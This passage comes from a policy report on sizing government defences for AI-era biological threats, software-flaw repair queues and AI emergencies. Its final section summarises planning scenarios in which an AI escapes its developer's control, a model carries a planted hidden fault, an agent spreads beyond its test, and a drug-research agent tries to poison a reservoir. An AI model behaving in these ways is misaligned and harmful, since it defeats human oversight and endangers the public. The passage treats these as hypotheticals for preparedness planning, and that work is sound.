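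The exercise ran one scenario with ten groups of people, so it revealed more about how officials disagree than about how much capacity they need. British planners had already learned from Covid-19 that relying on a single scenario can be badly misleading. An accident would probably start in one place, with nobody trying to avoid detection. RAND could test the capabilities harder by keeping the same virus but starting outbreaks in three cities, or by assuming that standard tests miss it.

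### Harvard's plan for detection, attribution and response

A central criticism in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report published in August 2026 (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues), is that the United States has no agreed standard for how much of the population biological monitoring should cover or how long a new disease may spread before the system detects it. The report calls on the White House to set both figures but does not propose a maximum delay itself.

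Existing systems mostly look for known diseases. BioWatch, a network of about 600 air samplers that began in 2003, takes 12 to 36 hours to identify an agent and can miss one that has no test. It played no part in detecting Covid-19. The national wastewater programme, built during that pandemic, covers between 42 and 47 per cent of the population (the Harvard report gives both figures) and also relies mainly on tests for known diseases. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want every wastewater site to switch within five years to *metagenomic sequencing*, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect an unknown virus. They also want next-day sequencing of priority samples at sites covering 80 per cent of the population. Detection is the most fully specified part of their plan because these targets include a date and a quantity.

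Attribution means working out whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and who caused it. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9 per cent of a set of engineered DNA samples. A wrong answer could lead a government to accuse the wrong country. The laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are also largely absent from the public databases used to train such systems. The United States still has no system to combine health data with police and intelligence data quickly, and no established way to identify unusual genetic signatures that match no known pathogen.

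A 2022 national strategy called for officials to characterise a biological threat within a week of obtaining a suitable sample. This time limit is useful, but a laboratory that can handle one sample in a week may not manage 500. Planners would also have to specify how many samples to expect before they could tell how many laboratories and analysts to fund.

Attribution could also deter some attackers, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues rely heavily on this argument. It is persuasive when the attacker is a government, which has something to lose. It is much weaker for a lone attacker who expects to die or wants to be known, and it does not apply to accidents.

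For response, they propose a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. Their model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines commit aircraft to the military in advance. They also want emergency response teams and hospitals always ready to run clinical trials. The executive summary does not set the size of the reserve or the number of teams, so these measures, like the capabilities from Viral Uplift, still need to be sized.

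Meanwhile, some existing capacity is disappearing. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion in grants that paid for outbreak detection and laboratories. A court has blocked these cuts for the 23 states that sued and the District of Columbia. Even if the requirement stayed the same, cuts like these would widen the capability gap.

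### Sizing early warning

The value of faster detection depends on how quickly a disease spreads. If infections double every three days, a country that detects an outbreak ten days late has about ten times as many people to trace, test and treat. If they double every five days, the same delay leaves it with four times as many.

In the Covid-19 pandemic, wastewater monitoring gave four to seven days' warning before a surge in patients. If infections doubled every three days, starting the response that much earlier would mean 2.5 to 5 times fewer infections when it began. The table compares several ways planners can get more warning, using invented figures and the same doubling time.

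| Change to the network | Days gained | Infections at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sample every day instead of every week | 3 | Half as many |
| Produce results in one day instead of seven | 6 | A quarter as many |
| Sequence ten times as much genetic material | 10 | A tenth as many |

The last row assumes that ten times as much sequencing detects a virus when it is a tenth as common. Each further ten days of warning would require another tenfold increase in sequencing, so the cost rises much faster than the warning time. While samples still wait in a queue, faster transport and laboratory work may well be a better use of the money.

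Published costs allow only a rough estimate. The federal government spent about $500 million between 2021 and 2024 on its wastewater network, which covered roughly 47 per cent of the population. At the same cost per person, 80 per cent coverage would cost about $850 million. That is probably too low, because the remaining communities are smaller and more scattered, and because metagenomic sequencing costs much more than the existing tests. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out both problems, but their chapter on detection does not include a cost for the network they recommend. Without one, a finance ministry cannot tell whether more sequencing or faster laboratories would add a day of warning at lower cost.

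The network also needs people to investigate its alarms. If 1,000 sites report every day and each report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a false alarm, the country will get a false alarm about every ten days. If the error rate is ten times higher, it will get about one a day. A team that can investigate one alarm a week could keep up in the first case but not in the second.

Coverage matters more for deliberate attacks than for natural outbreaks. An attacker who knows which cities have monitoring can choose one without it. The disease will eventually reach a monitored city, but only after spreading elsewhere for some time. Planners should therefore test the network against an outbreak that begins in the worst place for detection, as well as one that begins in a random place.

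Early-warning networks can detect an outbreak furthest ahead of doctors when people become infectious long before they feel ill. RAND (2025) studied a "silent" scenario, in which a pathogen infects much of the population before symptoms appear, and a "fast" one, in which a lethal disease spreads rapidly. If the first patients fall ill 60 days after infection and infections double every ten days, infections will have grown 64-fold by the time a doctor sees the first case. A network that looks only for known diseases, or only for people with symptoms, would probably miss most of that growth. In the fast scenario, even the best network may give only a few days' warning, and protective equipment matters more.

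### Sizing protection

A fast, lethal epidemic could kill people indirectly if the staff of hospitals, power stations, waterworks and food suppliers stay at home. A government could set a requirement that ten million essential workers be able to keep working safely for 90 days. If each worker uses two disposable respirators a day, the calculation is:

10 million workers × 2 a day × 90 days = 1.8 billion disposable respirators

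If workers use reusable respirators, the country needs ten million, plus replacement filters and some spares in different sizes. The US stockpile's 90-day goal of 300 million disposable N95 respirators would last these workers 15 days.

Reusable respirators also make the stockpile less dependent on how long the epidemic lasts, which is one of planners' least certain assumptions. If it lasts 180 days, the country needs twice as many disposable respirators, or 3.6 billion, but with reusable ones it needs only extra filters. The number of workers still matters for both, and if 30 million people turn out to be essential, the country needs three times as many of either kind.

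Reusable respirators may also be cheaper. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a disposable respirator costs 50 cents and lasts five years in storage, while a reusable one costs $25 and lasts ten. The first purchase would cost $900 million for disposables and $250 million for reusables. Replacing expiring stock would then cost $180 million a year for disposables and $25 million a year for reusables, not counting filters.

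These figures assume that the respirators fit and that workers have them in time. Most respirators would need to be stored near workplaces before an attack, because an epidemic would hit many regions at once, leaving them unable to lend to one another. If distribution takes nine days and infections double every three days, infections will have grown eightfold by the time everyone has a respirator. A requirement should therefore include the number of respirators, the share of workers who have tried one on, and the hours needed to hand them out.

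### Building time and the pace of AI

AI developers can release a new model much faster than a government can build most of these defences. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November, an average of 11 weeks apart. The table shows roughly how many more versions would appear at that pace while a country prepared each defence. The lead times for the respirator stock and factory are assumptions.

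| Defence | Lead time | New model versions |
|---|---|---|
| New vaccine, at the international goal | 100 days | 1 |
| New vaccine, at the pace of Covid-19 | 327 days | 4 |
| Respirator stock from existing factories | 1 year | 5 |
| New respirator factory | 2 years | 10 |
| Sequencing at every US wastewater site | 5 years | 24 |

The Covid-19 figure runs from 10 January 2020, when Chinese scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence, to 2 December, when Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine. Neither vaccine row includes the time needed to make and deliver billions of doses.

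A new model version does not necessarily make an attack easier, and Mowshowitz considered the latest gain in biology modest. Nobody knows how much time will pass between the first sign that AI can give attackers much more help and the first attack that uses that help, which is what planners most need to know. Safeguards may lengthen that time by keeping the most capable models away from attackers for a while, but evidence of what models can do arrives late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By December 2026, the models they tested were well over a year old.

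Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that governments should agree on clear triggers for action before a crisis. Triggers work well for measures officials can take quickly, such as daily sampling, moving respirators out of warehouses or calling up contact tracers. They are not much use for a factory that takes two years to build if the warning comes only six months ahead. Governments have to start such projects on present evidence or accept that they will not be ready.

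Governments would still need other defences even with a faster vaccine. If infections doubled every three days, 100 days of unchecked spread would in theory turn one infection into more than eight billion. In practice the epidemic would slow as it ran out of people to infect, but a vaccine that arrived on day 100 would still come too late for most people. Respirators, tracing and isolation would have to slow the disease first, so they would need to be ready before the outbreak.

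### General or specific defences

A respirator or a sequencing network works against many diseases, while a vaccine or antitoxin usually works against one or a few. In *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) argue for general capacity because computer predictions can't reliably identify dangerous new proteins. They tested three prediction tools on 13 known interactions between viruses and human cells, and the tools missed between four and six of them. None detected any of four altered versions of a coronavirus protein that laboratory tests had shown to bind to human cells.

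This is good evidence against relying on those tools to filter out new designs. Screening still has a use, since the authors accept that comparing a sequence with a database works well for known pathogens. They want factories that can switch to emergency production within days, but do not estimate how many doses the factories should make. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) proposes a layered defence, which includes both prevention and response, but a government must still decide how to divide the money between them.

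Suppose that, for the same money, a country can buy either a general defence that prevents 30 per cent of deaths in any epidemic, or a set of medicines that prevents 90 per cent of deaths but only for the diseases on a list. The medicines are the better purchase if more than a third of the expected harm comes from diseases on the list. That share should fall as AI helps attackers to design new agents, and it will also fall if attackers find out what is on the list and avoid it.

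For now, the developers' evidence points partly the other way. Anthropic concluded in September that its model could help with known weapons but fell short of what is needed to develop new ones. If so, AI has first increased the danger from agents for which countries already hold medicines, and it would be too early for a government to sell its anthrax and smallpox stocks to pay for general defences. It would make more sense to maintain those stocks and put most new money into general capacity, which takes a long time to build and will be needed if models become able to help develop new weapons. The National Academies have been planning a study of medical countermeasures against threats designed with AI, which could help test this judgment.

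### Whether natural pandemics already justify the spending

A sceptical finance minister might answer that the case for these measures doesn't depend on AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for defences against all biological threats, "no matter what the source", and people need respirators against an airborne virus whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

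The minister is right about most of the capacity. British officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year, three times Righetti's central estimate for attacks with an AI coach. Adding Righetti's estimate of today's risk gives a total of 3.15 per cent, and adding the estimate with the coach instead gives 4 per cent. If natural and deliberate epidemics were equally deadly, the coach would make a defence that worked against both just over a quarter more valuable. That would support a somewhat larger stockpile, but not a separate one for AI. At the top of Righetti's range, however, attacks would have about a 13 per cent chance of causing an epidemic each year, and the same defence would be about five times as valuable as it is today.

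The risk of natural pandemics has justified more biosecurity spending for decades, but governments have not fully funded it, as the unfunded requirements of the US stockpile show. AI might give ministers a new reason to pay, but agencies can also use it to justify spending they already wanted. A budget request should therefore state how much capacity natural pandemics require and then list what AI-enabled attacks would add.

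Some of those additions are needed mainly for deliberate attacks. An attacker could target cities without monitoring, start outbreaks in several places on the same day or design a pathogen to evade standard tests. Preparing for this would require more monitoring sites in neglected areas, more investigation teams and a greater ability to trace an engineered virus to its source.

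## Cyber defence: how much repair capacity AI-found flaws demand

Cyber planners can count much of their workload, whereas biosecurity planners have to guess how many attacks to expect. People who find a flaw that could let an attacker into a piece of software can register it in CVE, a public catalogue. For each entry, the software's maker has to write a repair, or patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. In 2026 AI helped to more than double the number of entries in a single year.

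### The surge of 2026

The number of software flaws catalogued as CVEs in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, by the security company VulnCheck's count. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites VulnCheck's figure of 100,222 and a slightly lower 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The monthly number also rose during the year, with Google's researchers counting 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 in the first eight months. If it counts in roughly the same way as CVE.ICU, about 16,000 flaws a month were added between the end of August and mid-November.

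The number of flaws Microsoft publishes each month jumped from about 100 before June to 975 in September and 1,415 in October. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports these counts, using figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. Attackers had already used three of September's flaws and one of October's.

Forecasters underestimated the increase. Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) cites a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 flaws for 2026. A government that hired to handle that number would have been a third short by mid-November.

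A researcher at VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes. Organisations that issue CVE numbers have been clearing old backlogs, and many open-source projects are getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. Part of the increase is therefore better record-keeping. Trend Micro also found that the share of flaws rated critical had roughly halved. Both findings make the surge less alarming, but they matter less for the workload, because someone still has to examine each entry, however old the flaw is.

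### Repair as a queue

A hypothetical group of software makers receives 1,000 reports of flaws a month and repairs 600, so its backlog grows by 400 a month. If AI doubles the number of reports and the group still repairs 600, the backlog grows by 1,400 a month.

| Reports a month | Repairs a month | Growth in backlog a month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 4,800 |
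| 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 16,800 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 9,600 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the reports makes the backlog grow three and a half times as fast, because the group was already repairing fewer flaws than were reported. If the group also doubles its repairs, as in the third row, the backlog still grows twice as fast as before. A government that expanded capacity only in line with the threat would therefore fall further behind.

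The backlog also determines how long each report waits. If the group works through reports in order, a new report's wait in months is the backlog divided by the number of repairs per month. With 4,800 reports ahead of it and 600 repairs a month, it waits eight months.

That is far longer than the people who find flaws are now willing to keep them secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time the company normally gives software makers before it publishes a flaw. For reports made from January 2027, the limit falls from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic reasons that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw will not stay secret for months. A group that makes 600 repairs a month can meet a 90-day deadline with up to 1,800 reports waiting, but a 30-day deadline with only 600. The new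 policy therefore cuts by two-thirds the backlog of serious flaws a software maker can safely carry, even if the number of reports does not rise.

### A real queue

Anthropic's flaw reports are the best public example of such a queue. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives partner organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects and reports what it finds to the maintainers, who look after the code. On 22 May, a message archived by Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's public dashboard as showing 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, 97 of them repaired. By 2 November the dashboard showed 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects, 629 of them repaired, according to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026).

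Each month for just over five months, maintainers received about 650 reports and made about 100 repairs. The number of reports without a repair rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At about 100 repairs a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them, even if Anthropic sent no more.

These figures probably overstate the shortage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers and warns that they may include false alarms, which need checking but no repair. Many were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to deal with them.

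A lower count of repairs has become better known. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and counted 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Poireault (2026) covered that review in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen checked the figures and found that the 217 are only the entries with the status "fixed". The 629 figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered Anthropic. It is the better measure of repair, though it covers only about one report in eight.

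VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain the sharp tone of its review, but the trend is hard to dismiss. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 2,096 flaws reported to maintainers and 202 fixed. Two months later, the ledger showed more than twice as many reports but only 15 more fixes.

Flaws also wait in several queues before they reach repair. By November Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, confirming 94 per cent of those reviewed. The company calls this human review its slowest step. In October it therefore launched a service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that opt in (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them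 themselves.

Checking reported flaws can take maintainers hours and confirm few of them. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. In an earlier case, they spent hours on five findings that Anthropic's model had marked as confirmed, and found one minor flaw. Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because so many were arriving.

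Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search that checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have repaired 80 per cent of its 120 findings. The sample is small and the figure is Cornelißen's own, but it suggests that some repair money would be better spent on checking reports before maintainers see them.

### Which flaws to repair

How much repair capacity a government needs depends on what it wants to prevent. Repairing every flaw in the 2026 catalogue would have meant about 100,000 repairs by mid-November. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of flaws, a share that has stayed stable. Repairing only those would have meant about 1,400 repairs.

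Even the smaller number varies by source. Greig reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025. Zero Day Clock shows 674 additions to lists of exploited flaws over the same period, but some of those flaws were published in earlier years. It warns against dividing one count by the other, both for this reason and because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. The 1,400 is therefore a rough planning figure.

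The number of exploited flaws has grown much more slowly than the number discovered. Talos found that published flaws rose by 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent. The Next Web reports that attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, compared with 194 in 2025. These figures are good evidence that most newly published flaws are not emergencies, but weaker evidence that attackers have gained little from AI, because the counts include only attacks that somebody noticed.

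Nobody knows in advance which 1,400 flaws attackers would choose. A government that did know could avoid most of the repair work. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends ranking flaws by evidence of exploitation, whether outsiders can reach the affected system, and the harm an attack would do, instead of by severity score alone. The table uses invented success rates to show what such a ranking might achieve.

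| Rule | Repairs | Exploited flaws left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Repair everything | 100,000 | 0 |
| Repair the riskiest tenth, which includes 90% of those exploited | 10,000 | 140 |
| Repair the riskiest fiftieth, which includes 60% of those exploited | 2,000 | 560 |
| Repair each flaw once attacks on it begin | 1,400 | 1,400 when the attacks begin |

The last rule is the cheapest, but it protects nobody from the first attacks. Under the second rule, only about one in eight repairs stops a real attack. A finance ministry may find the other seven wasteful, but teams make them because they don't know what attackers will do. Better prediction would reduce the number of unneeded repairs, so research into which flaws attackers choose could save more money than hiring more people to repair them.

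### How fast the repairs have to be

Most of the repair work inside governments is installation, which a count of repairs leaves out. A software maker writes a repair once, but a ministry that runs the software on 3,000 machines has to install it on each one.

Defenders have less time to repair flaws before attackers use them. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that, for exploited flaws, the average time from publication to attack fell from about two months in 2018 and 2019 to five days by 2023. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. The firms measure this time differently, so the figures don't form a single trend, though both sets show a decline.

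The required repair rate is the number of machines divided by the hours available. If the ministry can update 50 machines an hour, it needs 60 hours to update all 3,000, which meets a 72-hour deadline. In 24 hours it would update only 1,200. To meet a 24-hour deadline, it would have to update 125 an hour, or 250 if two urgent repairs came out on the same day.

Security researchers using models from OpenAI and Google reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. PHP's developers released emergency repairs on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before website owners could install the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others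 temporarily restricted access to their sites.

Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The break-ins prove that the flaws were usable, but not that attackers could have broken into well-protected sites. Quick repairs may have prevented mass exploitation, or the attack may have been hard to carry out on ordinary websites. The public evidence does not distinguish between these explanations, so officials should not conclude that the world's current repair capacity is adequate.

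Restricting access gave the owners time to install the repair. This is a separate capability, and a government could write a requirement for it, such as closing every affected public website to outsiders within two hours of a warning while keeping emergency information online. Meeting that requirement would take people with authority to take a site down at night and a simple backup page that does not use the faulty software.

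The case also shows that a flaw in such common software reaches almost every organisation on the same day, so neighbours have no staff to lend, and a security company with a hundred clients may get a hundred calls. A country that counts on borrowed help could overestimate its capacity, as the American counties did when each counted the other's ambulances.

### Deciding what must not fail

Government warnings have grown more urgent, but they give planners few numbers. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, published on 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They asked organisations to disconnect systems that do not need outside access, install repairs faster, replace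 unsupported software, limit who can log in, and rehearse for incidents.

The agencies acknowledge that none of this is new. It is still good advice, because the first and third measures reduce the number of repairs an organisation will need. But the statement doesn't specify how fast to install repairs or how many incidents to prepare for at once, so two companies could follow it and build very different capacities.

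GAO's broader assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), found that AI increases the reach and speed of familiar attacks and also helps defenders search code and network traffic. In one February case, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. More patches would not have stopped that attack, so a country can spend too much on repairing software and too little on basic security practices.

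GAO offers 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information, testing AI tools before use, and training, but does not estimate how many staff or machines any of them would need. It also found no widely accepted way to measure how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so planners cannot easily work out how many analysts an AI tool replaces.

Estonia's approach comes closer to a requirement. The country has faced sustained attacks since 2007, and the doctrine by Raieste and colleagues, a group of officials, academics and company experts, starts from the premise that a state cannot defend everything equally well. They sort the country's systems into three tiers:

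- The *minimum viable state* is what the country cannot lose for more than minutes, such as the population register, control of the electricity grid, emergency lines and the main payment systems.
- Regulated essential services, such as tax, customs and most of the health system, can run in a reduced form for hours or days.
- The wider economy has to meet a basic standard, with recovery on a best-effort basis.

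A system belongs in the top tier only if its loss would quickly threaten something like life, public order or the financial system, and if no reduced form of the service would be acceptable. Raieste and colleagues want to fix the list in law and cap its length, since every agency will want its own systems on it. Each system on the list needs a fallback that staff have already used. In 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards over a flaw in their chips. The country kept working because people had another way to prove who they were.

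The tiers can greatly reduce the capacity a country needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 top-tier systems and 5,000 second-tier systems need an urgent repair, and each takes four hours to update and test. Finishing them all in one day would take 2,600 people working eight-hour shifts. If the second tier can wait up to ten days, 260 people are enough, with 100 of them finishing the top tier on the first day and then helping with the rest.

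This approach is much like Davis's, which specifies results and leaves the means open. Its weakness is that systems depend on one another, so an attacker may enter through a neglected third-tier system and reach one in the first tier. Raieste and colleagues recognise this and want a register of each top-tier system's dependencies. Two of them work for Nortal, a technology company with a public-sector business, so they have an interest in governments rebuilding their systems. But the argument for setting priorities doesn't depend on who does the rebuilding.

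### Government staff and reserve teams

Raieste and colleagues want governments to size their cyber workforce to a measured threat, as defence ministries size armies, and to report publicly whether the workforce is growing as fast as the threat. They would plan professionals, reservists, students and shared teams from allied countries as a single workforce. Their doctrine sets no target for any of these groups. A target may be hard to set because the threat could be measured by the number of flaws, which doubled this year, or by the number of exploited flaws, which grew far less.

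Staffing does not always follow either measure. CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 at the end, just before the surge. American states have rated cyber among their weakest capabilities since 2013.

Reserve teams can add surge capacity, but volunteers and reservists usually have other jobs, often in the same field. A reserve is useful when one ministry is under attack, but in a case like PHP the reservists' employers would need them on the same day. Planners should therefore count only reservists whose employers have agreed to release them during a national emergency.

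The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, created under the Cyber Solidarity Act, relies on private security firms that agree in advance to help member states and EU institutions with serious incidents. In August 2025 the European Commission gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, €36 million to run the reserve for three years.

That is €12 million a year for 27 countries. At an assumed price of €1,500 per expert per day, it would buy 8,000 expert days. If a serious incident takes ten experts 30 days, the reserve could handle about 26 incidents a year, or roughly one for each country. A flaw that caused such incidents in 20 countries in the same week would cost €9 million, which the budget could cover. But the firms would have to find 200 experts at once, while their private clients were probably asking for the same people. The reserve's capacity depends more on how many experts the contracts guarantee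 and how soon they must arrive than on the size of the fund.

### When the defenders are private

Governments do not own most of the software that needs repair, or most of the computers that run it, but regulators can influence the companies that run essential services. Raieste and colleagues propose independent audits, tougher security terms in government contracts, and a power to suspend an unsafe service or make it switch to its fallback, much as aviation authorities can ground aircraft.

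These powers do little for an open-source project that a few volunteers maintain. A regulator cannot sensibly order volunteers to work faster, and no single company that uses the code for free has much reason to pay for its upkeep. Yet a repair saves users far more work than it takes. If a flaw takes 16 hours to repair and 1,000 organisations would otherwise each spend two hours guarding against it, the repair saves those organisations 2,000 hours. The case for public money is strong because all users benefit and no single user can capture the whole benefit.

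AI companies offer some help. Anthropic, for example, includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can, agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings, and gives eligible maintainers free use of its models for six months. But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the company's free scanning service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed. The projects that most need more capacity are therefore poorly placed to use the service. To fill this gap, a government could pay for shared teams that check reports and write repairs for several overloaded projects.

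### When AI does the repairs

AI is also increasing repair capacity. The best models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent this year. Models can now help write the repairs too. APNIC describes how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed hundreds of flaws in a single release with AI's help.

Whether this reduces the number of people a country needs depends on which part of the work gets faster. All the figures in the table are invented, including the assumptions that half of all reports are genuine and that each person works 150 hours a month.

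| Reports a month | Hours to check each report | Hours to repair each genuine flaw | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 16 | 160 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 8 | 107 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 8 | 80 |

If AI doubles the number of reports but halves only the repair time, the country needs a third more people than before. The number returns to 80 only if checking also becomes twice as fast. Compared with the second row, the tools in the last row save the work of 80 people. If each person costs $150,000 a year, a government could spend up to $12 million a year on computing and software, or $500 a report, before hiring became cheaper. Most of the extra requirement would then be a computing budget.

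GAO suggests that critical security work should have a fallback, such as manual procedures, in case an AI tool fails. This requires keeping some analysts who still know how to do the work. GAO also suggests requiring human approval before an AI tool takes a drastic step such as disconnecting a hospital. Raieste and colleagues would let AI contain minor incidents without waiting for a person, within rules set beforehand. The two positions are compatible if officials decide in advance which incidents count as minor, though a defender who misjudges an incident could cut off a service people depend on.

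Extra staff and computing power cannot speed up every repair. Web browsers and modern online services can test and install a patch almost at once. Power stations and waterworks are harder to patch because they run continuously on old equipment and have few chances to test changes (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). If an operator can stop a control system for updates only four times a year, a patch may wait three months even if an AI model wrote it in an hour. Such operators need a duplicate system that can take over during an update, or a way to cut the old one off from the internet. Both take much longer to build than software takes to patch, so they should come early in a spending plan.

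Planners also have to judge how long the surge will last. Talos expects it to level off once AI has worked through the stock of old code. This forecast does little to help Cisco, its parent company, sell its products for protecting systems that await repair. But developers now use AI to write new code very quickly, which could introduce new flaws as fast as others repair the old ones.

How long a surge in reports lasts affects what kind of capacity to buy. Suppose that reports in the hypothetical queue stay at 2,000 a month for 18 months and then fall to 800. If the group continued to make 600 repairs a month, it would have 25,200 reports waiting after 18 months, and the backlog would still be growing. If it hired enough permanent staff for 2,000 repairs a month, more than half of them would have nothing to repair once reports fell. It would do better to build permanent capacity for 800 repairs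 a month and cover the other 1,200 with temporary contracts and rented computing, which it could extend if the surge continued.

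## Incident response: how many people an AI emergency needs

When an AI system causes an emergency, or helps someone cause one, a government has to find out about it, establish the cause, decide which agency leads, limit the harm and inform the public. Existing emergency services can do much of this without knowing anything about AI. But some of the work needs people who can examine a model or interpret the records of what an AI agent did, and most of them work for private companies. A government has to decide how many of these specialists it needs and how to get them within days.

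### From a hotline to three capacities

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gave the subject its name and defined it as the US government's ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats from AI. The paper draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare for events they cannot predict. It works through three scenarios: an AI system escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get past a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

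In the first scenario, some of the developer's employees are worried but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline answered by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with company employees, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in the nuclear industry. They also want an emergency unit, written plans with triggers for action, and regular drills.

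A year later, RAND studied loss of control in more detail. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments and developers had no agreed warning signs or clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

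The missing threshold makes it hard to size a team, because a government that treats every misbehaving agent as an emergency needs many more people than one that waits for a hospital to lose power. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes the same difficulty among participants in three exercises. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed model for cyber attacks, and participants had to decide when the attacks stopped being a routine problem and became a national crisis. They also had a reason to delay, because acting against the developer meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong company.

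*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington research organisation Center for a New American Security (CNAS), divides preparedness into situational awareness (noticing and understanding new risks), policy agility (changing rules quickly) and incident response (containing the damage and learning from it). It recommends that officials define "AI incident" to distinguish attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures of AI systems. The main US plan for cyber incidents dates from 2016 and went eight years without a substantive revision.

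CNAS also proposes a board to investigate serious AI incidents, with full-time members and the power to demand evidence. An earlier board for cyber incidents had part-time members and no such power, and completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The proposed board would also help planners, who need to know how long real incidents last and how many people respond to each one.

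By July 2026, researchers from 13 countries had also made this work a higher priority. That year's *Singapore Consensus*, an agreed list of research priorities, added societal resilience as a fourth main area of AI safety because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

### Seven crises and the people they need

The most detailed study of staffing is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues. It describes seven crises that the United States could plausibly face within two to five years, but does not present them as predictions or as equally likely.

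| Field | What happens | What AI specialists would do |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | A public model pieces together classified facts from open sources | Find out what it revealed and check other models |
| Defence | A military warning system raises alerts without the required human checks | Find the cause and check similar systems |
| Cyber | Another state has planted a hidden fault in a model that helps run infrastructure | Find the fault while the service keeps running |
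| Cyber | An experimental espionage agent spreads beyond its test | Find the copies and help cut them off |
| Biological | Thieves publish a model with strong biological design ability | Judge the danger and tighten security elsewhere |
| Biological | An attacker misuses a model to create a new pathogen | Trace the misuse and repair the safeguards |
| Chemical | A drug-research agent makes a toxic compound and tries to poison a reservoir | Shut it down and look for related agents |

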